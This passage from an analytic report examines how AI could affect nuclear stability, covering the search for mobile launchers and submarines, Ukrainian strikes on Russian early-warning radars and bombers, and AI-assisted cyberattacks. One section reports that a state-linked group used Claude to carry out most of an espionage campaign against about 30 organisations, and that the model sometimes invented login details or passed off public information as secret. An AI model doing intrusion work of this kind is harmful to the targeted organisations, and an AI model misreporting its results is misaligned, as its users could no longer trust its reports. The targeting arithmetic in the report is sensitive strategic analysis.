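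A second look with a different sensor would remove many false targets, but it takes time, and the launcher may move in the meantime. The attacker therefore has to track the launcher, which means recognising the same vehicle each time a satellite passes, even after it has driven through a tunnel or among similar trucks. Finally, the attacker has to send the launcher's position to its strike forces, and their weapons have to arrive before the launcher has gone far. Michael Horowitz (2026) emphasises this last delay in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. An attacker would have to track launchers across a large country and strike them at the same moment while the enemy was trying to hide them.

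In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80. The official survey of the air war could not confirm that planes had destroyed any, and it concluded that most of the objects they hit were decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same on infrared and radar. This evidence is old, and the coalition had neither today's drones nor image-recognition software. The United States prepared much more thoroughly for a second Scud hunt in 2003, but no Scuds appeared, so the preparations were never tested.

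### How many weapons one launcher takes

An attacker who does not know exactly where a launcher is can still destroy it by hitting everywhere it might be. If a launcher can travel at speed v in any direction, and t is the time since the attacker last saw it, it is somewhere in a circle of radius v × t. If each weapon destroys everything within a distance r, the number of weapons needed is roughly the area of the large circle divided by the area of a small one:

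N ≈ (v × t / r)²

Suppose, for illustration, that the launcher drives at 60 km/h and that each nuclear weapon destroys it within 3 km.

| Time since the last sighting | Area where the launcher could be | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 79 square km | about 3 |
| 10 minutes | 314 square km | about 11 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 square km | about 100 |

The number of weapons needed rises with the square of the delay, so halving the delay reduces the number by three quarters. These figures are somewhat too low, because round areas of destruction cannot cover a larger circle without overlapping. Covering the five-minute circle completely takes six weapons rather than three. But a heavy launcher has to stay on roads or firm ground, which may rule out much of the circle.

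The delay between imaging a launcher and striking it includes the weapon's flight time. A land-based missile takes nearly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so an attacker who could not correct the missile's aim in flight would need about 100 weapons per launcher. A submarine close to the coast could strike much sooner. Pimpale estimates that its missiles could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes on a low path. With a ten-minute flight, software that cut image analysis from ten minutes to one would reduce the total delay from 20 minutes to 11, and the number of weapons needed from about 44 to about 13.

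False targets increase the number of weapons an attacker needs. In the earlier example, the attacker had 195 targets, of which 95 were launchers. Hitting all 195 would take about 585 weapons after a five-minute delay and over 2,100 after a ten-minute delay. The five launchers that the software missed would still survive.

### MacDonald's study of radar satellites

In *Hide and Seek* (2021), Thomas MacDonald, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out what it would take to track launchers with radar satellites. He designed several constellations and used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how well each would detect launchers. This kind of simulation runs a situation many times under randomly chosen conditions and counts the results. He also modelled how uncertain the searcher would be about each launcher's position. To plan the attack, he used geometric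 tiling, a way of covering an area with shapes, as the weapons in the example cover the circle. He applied the models to attacks on an adversary of equal strength and on a weaker one, using real nuclear forces as a guide.

MacDonald found that tracking mobile missiles with radar satellites would require 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Several countermeasures that were cheap or already available would defeat such a system. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make the missiles much less survivable, then or in the near future.

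Radar satellite surveillance may become less expensive than past estimates suggest. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a constellation of 21 large radar satellites that would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, although each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that a large one can. Based on area alone, about 2,100 small satellites could match the 21 large ones for $10–21 billion, before launch and operating costs. The small satellites might still be worse at detecting slow vehicles.

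Countermeasures might still work even if satellites become cheaper. On the podcast with Winter-Levy, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, mentioned some that MacDonald has described. A state can hang netting over its roads so that satellites cannot tell which sections have launchers under them, and build decoys that look and move like launchers. It can move the real ones in short bursts when satellites are least likely to detect them. In wartime it could also attack the satellites, though this would be far more provocative. Driving a launcher at 85 km/h instead of 60 doubles the area the attacker has to hit.

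In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford University, MacDonald (2023) argued that earlier research underestimated how hard mobile launchers are to track because it assumed that their owners would operate them badly. By his analysis, simple changes in how crews operate the launchers would keep them safe today, even from several kinds of sensor working together. This conclusion depends on crews making those changes. A country that seldom sends its launchers out, or always uses the same few roads, gives the searcher much of the information that satellites would otherwise have to collect.

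### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but the sea distorts it and shipping adds noise. Submarines are also getting quieter as the oceans get louder. Winter-Levy says nuclear-powered submarines can be so hard for other submarines to detect that they sometimes collide.

Searchers can also look for the disturbance that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that ordinary sensors can detect a submarine with low magnetism from a few hundred metres. A superconducting sensor with 1,000 times the sensitivity might detect one from a few kilometres, and the theoretical limit may be about 10 km. At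 sea, however, natural changes in the Earth's field are far larger than the signal.

A submarine that moves fast near the surface makes waves 10–20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A missile submarine on patrol has no need to travel this way. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots, it makes no detectable waves.

Machine learning could combine faint signals from many of these sensors and separate them from the background. According to Horowitz, the US Navy research effort Task Force Ocean collected data about the sea and tried to train software to track submarines better than people do. Uncrewed vessels could carry the sensors. In 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA finished in-water tests of a prototype of Manta Ray, its long-range underwater drone. The navy has also tested small drones that land on the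 sea, listen for a submarine and then take off again to follow it.

The size of the ocean limits what these tools can do. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even if each sensor could reliably detect a submarine 5 km away, watching the whole area continuously would take millions of floating sensors. Scanning it once a day would take about 10,000 flying drones, comparable to the number of commercial aircraft in the air at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, all operating continuously. Better software might extend each sensor's range, but the sensors would still have to send their data back, and underwater communication is slow and difficult.

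Submarines are easier to find where they have to pass through a narrow stretch of water. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says that this advantage never came close to allowing the United States to disarm the Soviet Union, but the period still shows that a navy can struggle for years to hide its submarines. British and Chinese submarines also have to use known passages today, though Horowitz thinks that watching even these would take so many sensors that better batteries and smaller electronics would be needed as well as AI.

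A searcher who found a submarine would have to keep following it. Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered drone could match its speed and endurance. The submarine's navy could release hundreds or thousands of cheap decoys that imitated its magnetic field, or play recordings of its sound elsewhere. Russia and China can also protect their submarines by keeping them close to home, within range of their own forces and underwater sensors.

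An attacker would have to find all the submarines at sea at the same time, because each may carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites the naval analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for 20 years or more. The public evidence supports this for countries that keep several quiet submarines at sea, but less so for a country with only one or two on patrol, since an enemy could concentrate its whole search on them.

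### The dispute over concealment

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue that the computer revolution has made nuclear forces around the world far more vulnerable. In their view, accurate missiles have largely cancelled the protection of hardened silos, and better sensors are now making forces harder to hide. They don't think all arsenals are becoming equally vulnerable, since countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable, though at a high cost. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the US, also describes major powers' growing ability to destroy moving targets, particularly mobile missiles.

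Lieber and Press illustrate their argument with an American search for North Korean launchers. As Loss summarises it, 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Eight drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, could constantly watch about 97% of the road network. North Korea is small and relies heavily on land-based missiles, which favours the searcher.

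Loss objects that this scenario treats a launcher as found once it appears in the data, although somebody still has to recognise it. In 2019 he thought that AI would improve recognition only slightly, partly because it could not infer a vehicle's purpose from its appearance as people can. This part of his argument is weaker now because image recognition has improved a great deal. His point about testing still holds, because nobody can confirm that a system will find every launcher in a war without trying it against an enemy who is hiding them, and doing that could start the war.

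The sceptics put more weight on how the hiding side can respond. Charles Glaser and Fetter argued in 2016 that China could counter American efforts to limit the damage China's nuclear forces could do. With Sankaran, Fetter describes a Soviet plan from the 1980s to hide an intercontinental missile and its launcher in an ordinary-looking articulated lorry. The loaded lorry would have weighed about the same as a commercial one, and nobody could have told it apart from hundreds of thousands of others in a satellite image. Software trained on pictures of military launchers could not detect a launcher disguised this way.

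AI can also help the side hiding its weapons. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues that AI may be as useful for deception as for detection. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a generative model that invents radio messages for cheap decoy transmitters, with hundreds of decoys for every real transmitter. They also note that adversarial examples, inputs made to cause errors, often deceive models other than the one they were designed for. A state could therefore test its camouflage on its own software, with some hope that it would also fool the enemy's.

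Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this contest of measures and countermeasures will continue, and that it favours the defender because the attacker needs near certainty. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. That question is a good test of the case for a disarming strike, but it is less decisive for a leader who expects to be attacked anyway, since he would compare an uncertain strike with an outcome he thought was even worse.

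Most of these writers agree that a rich and careful state can keep its forces hidden, but disagree mainly about how much this will cost and how reliably states will do it. On the technical question, the sceptics have the better evidence for large countries, because cheap countermeasures are very expensive for the searcher to overcome. AI can still affect nuclear risk, however, because a government cannot test its decoys against an enemy's secret software and so may remain afraid even when its launchers are safe. As Guest argued, mistakenly believing that its forces are vulnerable is enough to make a state more likely to strike first.

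### Forecasts for the 2030s

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) predicts that AI will make a disarming strike more feasible by making research and engineering much cheaper, as well as by analysing images. The paper argues that such a strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. It predicts that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten for the country with the best AI.

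The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI reduces the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the enemy has no such AI, the advantage shifts to the defender. The leading country could then afford large constellations of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived its first strike.

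Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could achieve this in two to five years. The estimate makes the modest assumption that AI will be able to do most programming and routine office work by the 2030s. Its assumption that costs will fall tenfold is more doubtful. At two public rocket companies that Pimpale examined, research and development accounted for 28–48% of spending, and much of the rest paid for materials, manufacturing and launch operations. If AI eliminated only the research and development costs, total costs would fall by less than half. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in manufacturing and administration. Pimpale expects such savings, especially in defence, where paperwork and security rules raise costs.

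A tenfold reduction would lower the cost of MacDonald's radar system from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which the United States or China could afford. The United States already plans a constellation of radar satellites and expects to launch the first in 2028. But adding radar satellites would not reveal a slow, deep submarine, because it would not produce waves for them to detect. Pimpale therefore adds satellites that search with pulses of laser light, which could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Clouds would interrupt that search, and underwater drones would have to take over tracking each submarine the satellites found.

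A country hiding its launchers may not need advanced AI to respond, because netting, decoys and tunnels depend mostly on labour and simple materials. Pimpale accepts that states can build such countermeasures fairly quickly, but expects the country leading in AI to find ways around them faster. This could happen if the lead were large and lasted for years. It would be harder if the lagging country noticed the build-up of satellites and interceptors, and thousands of these are difficult to hide.

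That visibility also creates a danger long before a disarming strike is possible. If governments believe that a rival's AI will eventually make their nuclear forces useless, they may build more weapons, allow less time for decisions or attack the rival's chip supply. Pimpale suggests a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but the leading country would have little reason to sign one. The forecast of a disarming strike in the 2030s is speculative, but these reactions would require only a widespread belief that such a strike might become possible.

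### Smaller arsenals and China's build-up

The number of weapons an attacker has to find matters as much as the quality of the search. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, and success against one does not affect success against another. The chance of destroying all n launchers is 0.95ⁿ. With 10 launchers it is about 60%, but with 100 it is less than 1%, and on average five would survive. A state with few launchers can therefore make itself much safer by building more.

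In practice, the attacker's successes would be correlated. If the defender had found a disguise that the software could not recognize, the attacker might miss dozens of launchers at once. If the software had detected a pattern in how the crews chose their hiding places, the attacker might find nearly all of them. The attacker would not know which was true until the attack was over.

China has worried about such an attack since long before the current interest in AI. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, an analysis from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Li (2007) concluded that China could not be sure its DF-31 mobile missiles would survive, given the size of the American arsenal. Li also doubted that a planned American radar system could track the missiles continuously. In 2022 China and Russia jointly criticised American plans to combine missile defence with accurate non-nuclear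 weapons that could carry out disarming strikes.

China has since greatly enlarged its nuclear forces, and the calculation above suggests why this would be a sensible response to better search. But it does not prove that AI caused the build-up. China may also want more weapons for prestige or for more freedom to act in a conflict over Taiwan, and American missile defence and accurate conventional missiles would worry it even without AI. The evidence supports no stronger claim than SIPRI's judgement that advanced US conventional weapons are probably one cause.

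A larger arsenal makes a disarming strike less tempting, but it can also worry other countries. Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States now expects to deter two major nuclear powers, and may look for technology that lets it do so without enlarging its own arsenal. Better search tools could be one such technology. China could respond with still more missiles, and the arms race could continue without either side gaining a usable advantage.

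### What a vulnerable state might automate

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability. A confident state has little reason to put unreliable software into its nuclear forces, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war might accept that risk, because a machine could detect an attack or order retaliation faster than people. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might find automation more tempting.

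One country's use of AI to look for launchers, a higher-order effect, could create a first-order risk if an adversary responds by automating its nuclear forces. This could happen even if the first country has never applied AI to its own nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that the most vulnerable states may also be the least willing to promise to keep humans in control of a launch, because they may think automatic retaliation is worth the risk.

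Horowitz acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to test such claims. Russia fits them only partly, because it has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone, despite having one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also thinks autocratic leaders may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers. North Korea and Russia are both autocracies, so it would be hard to tell whether fear of a first strike or fear of disloyalty was their stronger reason for preferring machines.

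China's build-up shows that a state with enough money can respond to vulnerability by adding weapons instead of automating them. Horowitz's argument is therefore most convincing for states that cannot afford many more launchers or quiet submarines. Even these states have cheaper options, such as decoys and better hiding places, that do not shorten the time for a decision.

The searching state may also become overconfident. Horowitz expects militaries to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it has disappointed them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. During the first period, leaders who overrate their surveillance may take more risks in a crisis. They would be slow to learn from experience, because a country can practise finding its own launchers but has few chances to check whether it has found all of an enemy's.

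A state that fears its adversary will get better at finding its mobile launchers and submarines can protect them with decoys, netting, tunnels and unpredictable patrols. These measures do not make the adversary more afraid, because they do not prepare the weapons for use. Launch on warning, automatic retaliation and letting local commanders order a launch may also deter an attack, but they increase the chance that a false alarm or an unauthorised act will start a war.

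## Attacks on satellites, radars and bombers in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has repeatedly attacked parts of Russia's nuclear deterrent during the war. Its drones have damaged a radar built to detect American missiles and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. On the first day of the war, hackers disabled part of a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces shared with civilians. None of these attacks led to the use of a nuclear weapon. As far as anyone has shown, AI played at most a small part in them, but it could make similar attacks cheaper and allow more attackers to carry them out.

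### The Viasat attack, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the hackers got into the network that managed the modems and sent commands that overwrote important data in the modems' memory. Most of the active modems in Ukraine and many elsewhere in Europe dropped off the network. The satellite was not damaged. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems in the following weeks.

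The cyberattack on Viasat's satellite network was probably meant to disrupt Ukrainian command as the Russian invasion began. CFR's *Targeting of Viasat’s satellite broadband service* (2022), an entry in a database of cyber operations, reports that Ukraine lost military communications. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, says that Britain, the United States and the European Union formally blamed Russia on 10 May 2022. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. Neither Viasat nor the Estonian centre mentions any use of AI.

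The disruption of the modems shows how far an attack on a shared commercial network can spread. Customers in Britain and France, two nuclear powers that were not at war, lost their connections, and the company Enercon lost remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The modems had no known nuclear role, so the attack cannot show how a nuclear power would react to losing its own nuclear communications. But if a similar attack accidentally cut one of the commercial satellite links that US nuclear command uses, Washington might have only hours to judge whether the attacker had meant to cut it. In 2022, the Western governments took 75 days to blame Russia publicly, although they may have been confident sooner.

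The attack also showed that separating users can limit the damage. Viasat served its government customers directly, through the same satellite but a different part of the network, and they kept their service.

### The strikes on early-warning radars, May 2024

On 22 or 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia. On 26 May another drone attacked a station at Orsk, near the border with Kazakhstan. Both stations belong to the network that warns Russia of a ballistic missile attack. Armavir's two radars have a range of about 6,000 kilometres, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. The station opened in 2009 to replace Soviet radars that were left in Ukraine after it became independent.

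Liang's (2024) *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the Armavir radars. Images of Orsk showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, later said the attack had put the Orsk radar out of action for six months, according to Online.UA's *DIU chief says Russia feels aftermath of Ukraine's strikes on strategic objects*. The images do not support his claim, but they could not have shown damage to the radar's electronics.

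A Ukrainian official said the strikes were meant to stop Russia from using the radars to track Ukrainian drones and missiles, according to *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024), a Washington Post report carried by Anchorage Daily News. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, doubts that the strikes helped much. The Armavir radar faces south and covers only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea. It could probably detect the ATACMS ballistic missiles that the United States had supplied to Ukraine, but these were already getting through Russian defences there. The Orsk radar faces the Middle East and western China and is too far away to be useful against Ukraine.

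Acton thinks the damage itself did little to weaken Russia's warning system, because other sensors cover some of the same areas. He worries more that Russia might expect further strikes on its radars, or suspect that Washington had ordered the attack to prepare for a nuclear war. A government that trusts its warning system less may be more inclined to launch on a false or misread alarm. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) adds that losing overlapping coverage could make false alarms harder to rule out. Starchak's *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (2025) says Russia has little coverage to spare, because it has few warning satellites and no radars outside its territory.

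Russia's public response was mild. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated online that the United States had known about the strikes or even directed them. On 3 June Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of irresponsibly failing to prevent the attacks. Acton suspects the government otherwise kept quiet because it was embarrassed.

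By coincidence, Russia began an exercise with tactical nuclear weapons near Ukraine on 21 May, just before the first strike. It had announced the exercise weeks earlier as a response to statements by Western officials. If the exercise had started a few days later and without notice, Western analysts could easily have mistaken it for a response to the loss of the radar.

Published accounts of the strikes describe long-range drones but do not mention AI. A radar station is a large building in a known place, so a drone does not need software that can recognise it.

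### Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024

On 19 November 2024 President Putin approved a new version of the document in which Russia describes when it might use nuclear weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions. Under one, which explicitly covers drones, Russia might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that an enemy had launched a massive attack with aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other flying weapons and that these had crossed the Russian border.

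The new doctrine also loosened the condition for nuclear use against a conventional attack. The 2020 doctrine allowed it only when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy", while the new text requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

A third condition allows nuclear use if an adversary's actions against critical state or military infrastructure would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. The 2020 doctrine already contained nearly the same condition, so it did not originate as a reply to the radar strikes. The War Zone quoted the 2020 version within days of the Armavir strike. That version was the rule that best fitted the attack and was four years old when Ukraine carried it out, but Russia did not act on it.

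Drones explain only part of the change. The doctrine lists them with bombers and hypersonic missiles, which NATO countries have or are developing but Ukraine mostly lacks. Kristensen and colleagues attribute the revision to the wider nuclear relationship between Russia and the West during the war. The new doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it, which seems aimed at the governments that arm Ukraine. The long debate over whether to let Ukraine fire ATACMS deeper into Russia may have caused the revision. President Biden's decision to allow it cannot have, because it was reported only two days before Putin approved the text, and Putin had already outlined the changes in September.

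Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans for using nuclear weapons. Later events suggest that the condition on drones gives Russia the option of a nuclear response but does not commit it to one. In October 2026, for example, the defence ministry said it had shot down 290 drones across the country during a Ukrainian attack, according to Africanews' *Russie : des bâtiments en flammes après une frappe ukrainienne* (2026). Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although it could have called this a massive attack by unmanned aircraft, since the doctrine does not say how many drones that takes.

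### Operation Spider's Web, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks near Russian air bases, some of them in Siberia and the Arctic. Each drone cost $600–1,000, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. At those prices, all 117 cost less than $120,000. The full operation took a year and a half to prepare and must have cost far more.

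Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine claims to have destroyed 41 aircraft (Security Service of Ukraine, *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*). A senior NATO official said that the drones had damaged 40 and destroyed at least 10 to 13 of them (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes*, 2025). US officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed around 10 (Reuters, *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). Ryabkov insisted that Russia had lost no aircraft and would repair all the damaged ones (Reuters, *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says*, 2025).

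Photographs and satellite images contradict both Ryabkov's account and the highest Ukrainian claim. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) concludes that Russia most likely lost seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four medium-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Russia no longer makes either type of bomber.

The attack hardly affected Russia's ability to retaliate, although the Tu-95MS can carry nuclear cruise missiles and is one of the two types of heavy bomber in Russia's nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2026 that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, with about 200 for bombers and the rest (89%) on land-based missiles and submarines. The bombers do not normally have nuclear weapons on board, and Kristensen and colleagues think the 200 warheads are at the Engels and Ukrainka bases. All the aircraft that Liang lists were at two other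 bases, Belaya and Olenya.

Ukraine may also have tried to hit the Ukrainka base in Russia's Amur region. The Russian defence ministry reported an attack in the region, but nobody has confirmed damage at the base. Russia would have found it much harder to treat a fire near stored nuclear warheads as an ordinary loss, even if there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

Accounts differ on AI's role in Operation Spider's Web. Ukraine's security service said that some drones switched to an AI-guided mode when they lost their signal and then followed planned routes, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025). An ordinary autopilot can also follow a planned route, so this does not show that AI recognised or chose any target. CSIS thinks that AI probably helped the human pilots to aim, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed an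 autonomous strike. CEPA's *Ukraine attack the Spider’s Web still needs humans* says AI may have guided the drones in the last moments of flight, but finds "no direct evidence" of it. The security service later credited its best drone operators. The operation would probably have succeeded without machine learning, because it depended mainly on getting the drones close to the bases unnoticed.

Putin told President Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond, according to StratNews Global. On 6 June Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukraine and called it retaliation, though it had carried out many such attacks before. The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web* recounts that one popular Russian military blog proposed threatening Ukraine with strategic nuclear weapons unless it surrendered. The Russian government made no such threat.

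Russia also moved its bombers. Satellite images since the attack show most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka, while the newer Tu-160s are scattered among several bases. The Tu-95s are now farther from Ukraine, but they are beside some of the nuclear weapons they would carry in a nuclear war. Another attack on them would therefore be more likely to look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. American analysts may also find it harder to tell whether bombers are there for protection from drones or to be loaded with nuclear warheads.

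### Who saw a nuclear threat

According to the entanglement argument, an attacker and its target may see the same strike differently. Avin and Amadae describe an attacker that does not know its target has a nuclear role. Ukraine must have known that its targets had one, because the roles of the radars and the bombers are public, but it gave this little weight. Budanov said that Ukrainian intelligence had no "red lines" and that talk of Russian escalation over strikes with Western weapons was a myth.

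American officials were more worried, especially about the radars. One said that the two stations had played no part in the war and that Russia might think Ukraine was attacking its ability to deter the United States. The United States told Ukraine of its concern. After Spider's Web, an official who spoke to Reuters mainly feared that Russia would take a harder line in peace talks. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said on television that attacking part of an opponent's nuclear forces raised the risk because nobody could be sure how the opponent would respond.

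Russian leaders' private views are unknown. In public, officials focused on who was behind the attacks. UNN's *Russians claim "foreign trace" in "Spiderweb" operation* reports that after Spider's Web, the Russian security service alleged that foreign partners had supervised the operation, and Ukraine denied that they had. This suspicion may be more dangerous than the loss of the aircraft. Russia can absorb losing seven bombers to Ukraine, but if the United States had destroyed them, Russia would have had to consider whether its missiles and submarines would be attacked next.

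The bombers' two roles probably made misunderstanding less likely. Russia had used them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine for three years, and a German general said that some were being readied for further attacks when the drones struck, according to StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia's Strategic Bombers*. Russian officials could therefore see an ordinary military reason to destroy them. Starchak argues that using the bombers for conventional strikes has, in practice, turned them into conventional weapons.

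By contrast, if Acton is right about its coverage, the Orsk radar was of almost no use in the war. A Russian officer looking for a conventional reason for the attack would have struggled to find one, and so might have considered a nuclear reason more seriously. When nuclear and conventional forces share a system, an enemy has more reason to attack it, but if the conventional use is visible, the victim also has a non-nuclear explanation for the attack. Attacks may therefore be most alarming when the system's conventional role is small or secret.

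### Drones that fly through jamming

Small drones usually depend on a radio link to a pilot or on satellite navigation, and a defender can jam both. Software that recognises the ground below or the target ahead lets a drone continue without them. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that AI was helping its drones hit targets more than 50 kilometres behind the front, where jamming is common. It said its forces had quadrupled their destruction of Russian equipment and supply routes at that distance within a few months (RBC-Ukraine, *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry*, 2026). The ministry has an interest in praising its weapons, and some of the increase may have come from using more drones. But the benefit is plausible, and SIPRI also says autonomy is especially valuable in electronic warfare.

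This weakens a cheap defence for nuclear powers. They could still protect bombers with solid shelters, but Starchak reports that Russia had built none by June 2025, partly because its planners assumed nobody would dare to attack its nuclear forces. He expects similar operations could target submarines in port or missile launchers.

A drone that works without a radio link also cannot receive an order to turn back. If a government learned during an attack that a target housed nuclear weapons, or agreed to a ceasefire while its drones were in the air, it might be unable to stop them. A drone that chooses its own targets could also cause accidental escalation if it had orders to attack ordinary aircraft and mistook a nuclear-armed bomber for one. No one has reported such an accident in Ukraine.

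### Cyberattacks with AI

At most, defenders can make a cyberattack too expensive or risky to be practical. Avin and Amadae expected machine learning to lower the cost of attacks, but in 2019 they had no public figures for how much.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

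A year later such attacks were more common and came from less capable groups. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate, but it is unclear how many of the breaches involved AI. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

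The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that models anyone can download trail the leading closed models by six to seven months in cyber skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A skill that only a few companies' models have in January may therefore be available to any government or criminal group by August.

The British agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The attacks do not mean nuclear command is now easy to break into. The suppliers, commercial satellite operators and telephone companies on which nuclear forces also depend are more likely victims than the core nuclear networks.

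More intruders would still make it harder for a state to tell who had broken into a network that its nuclear forces use, because it might have to consider hundreds of groups instead of a few governments. Any one attack would then be less likely to be the first move in a war, but a government that already fears war may blame its main enemy anyway. An enemy that was starting a war could also pass its attack off as the work of criminals.

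### The weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

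Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). No public report has linked the weaknesses, or any of the AI-assisted attacks described above, to a nuclear command network.

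The findings matter for shared communications because cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. An enemy that could break the secrecy might read a supplier's messages about where a nuclear force's equipment was going. If it could forge the proof of identity, it might send false commands to a commercial satellite that military forces also used. Nobody has said publicly whether the new weaknesses would allow either attack. Satellites are a particular worry because their cryptography may be hard to replace once they are in orbit.

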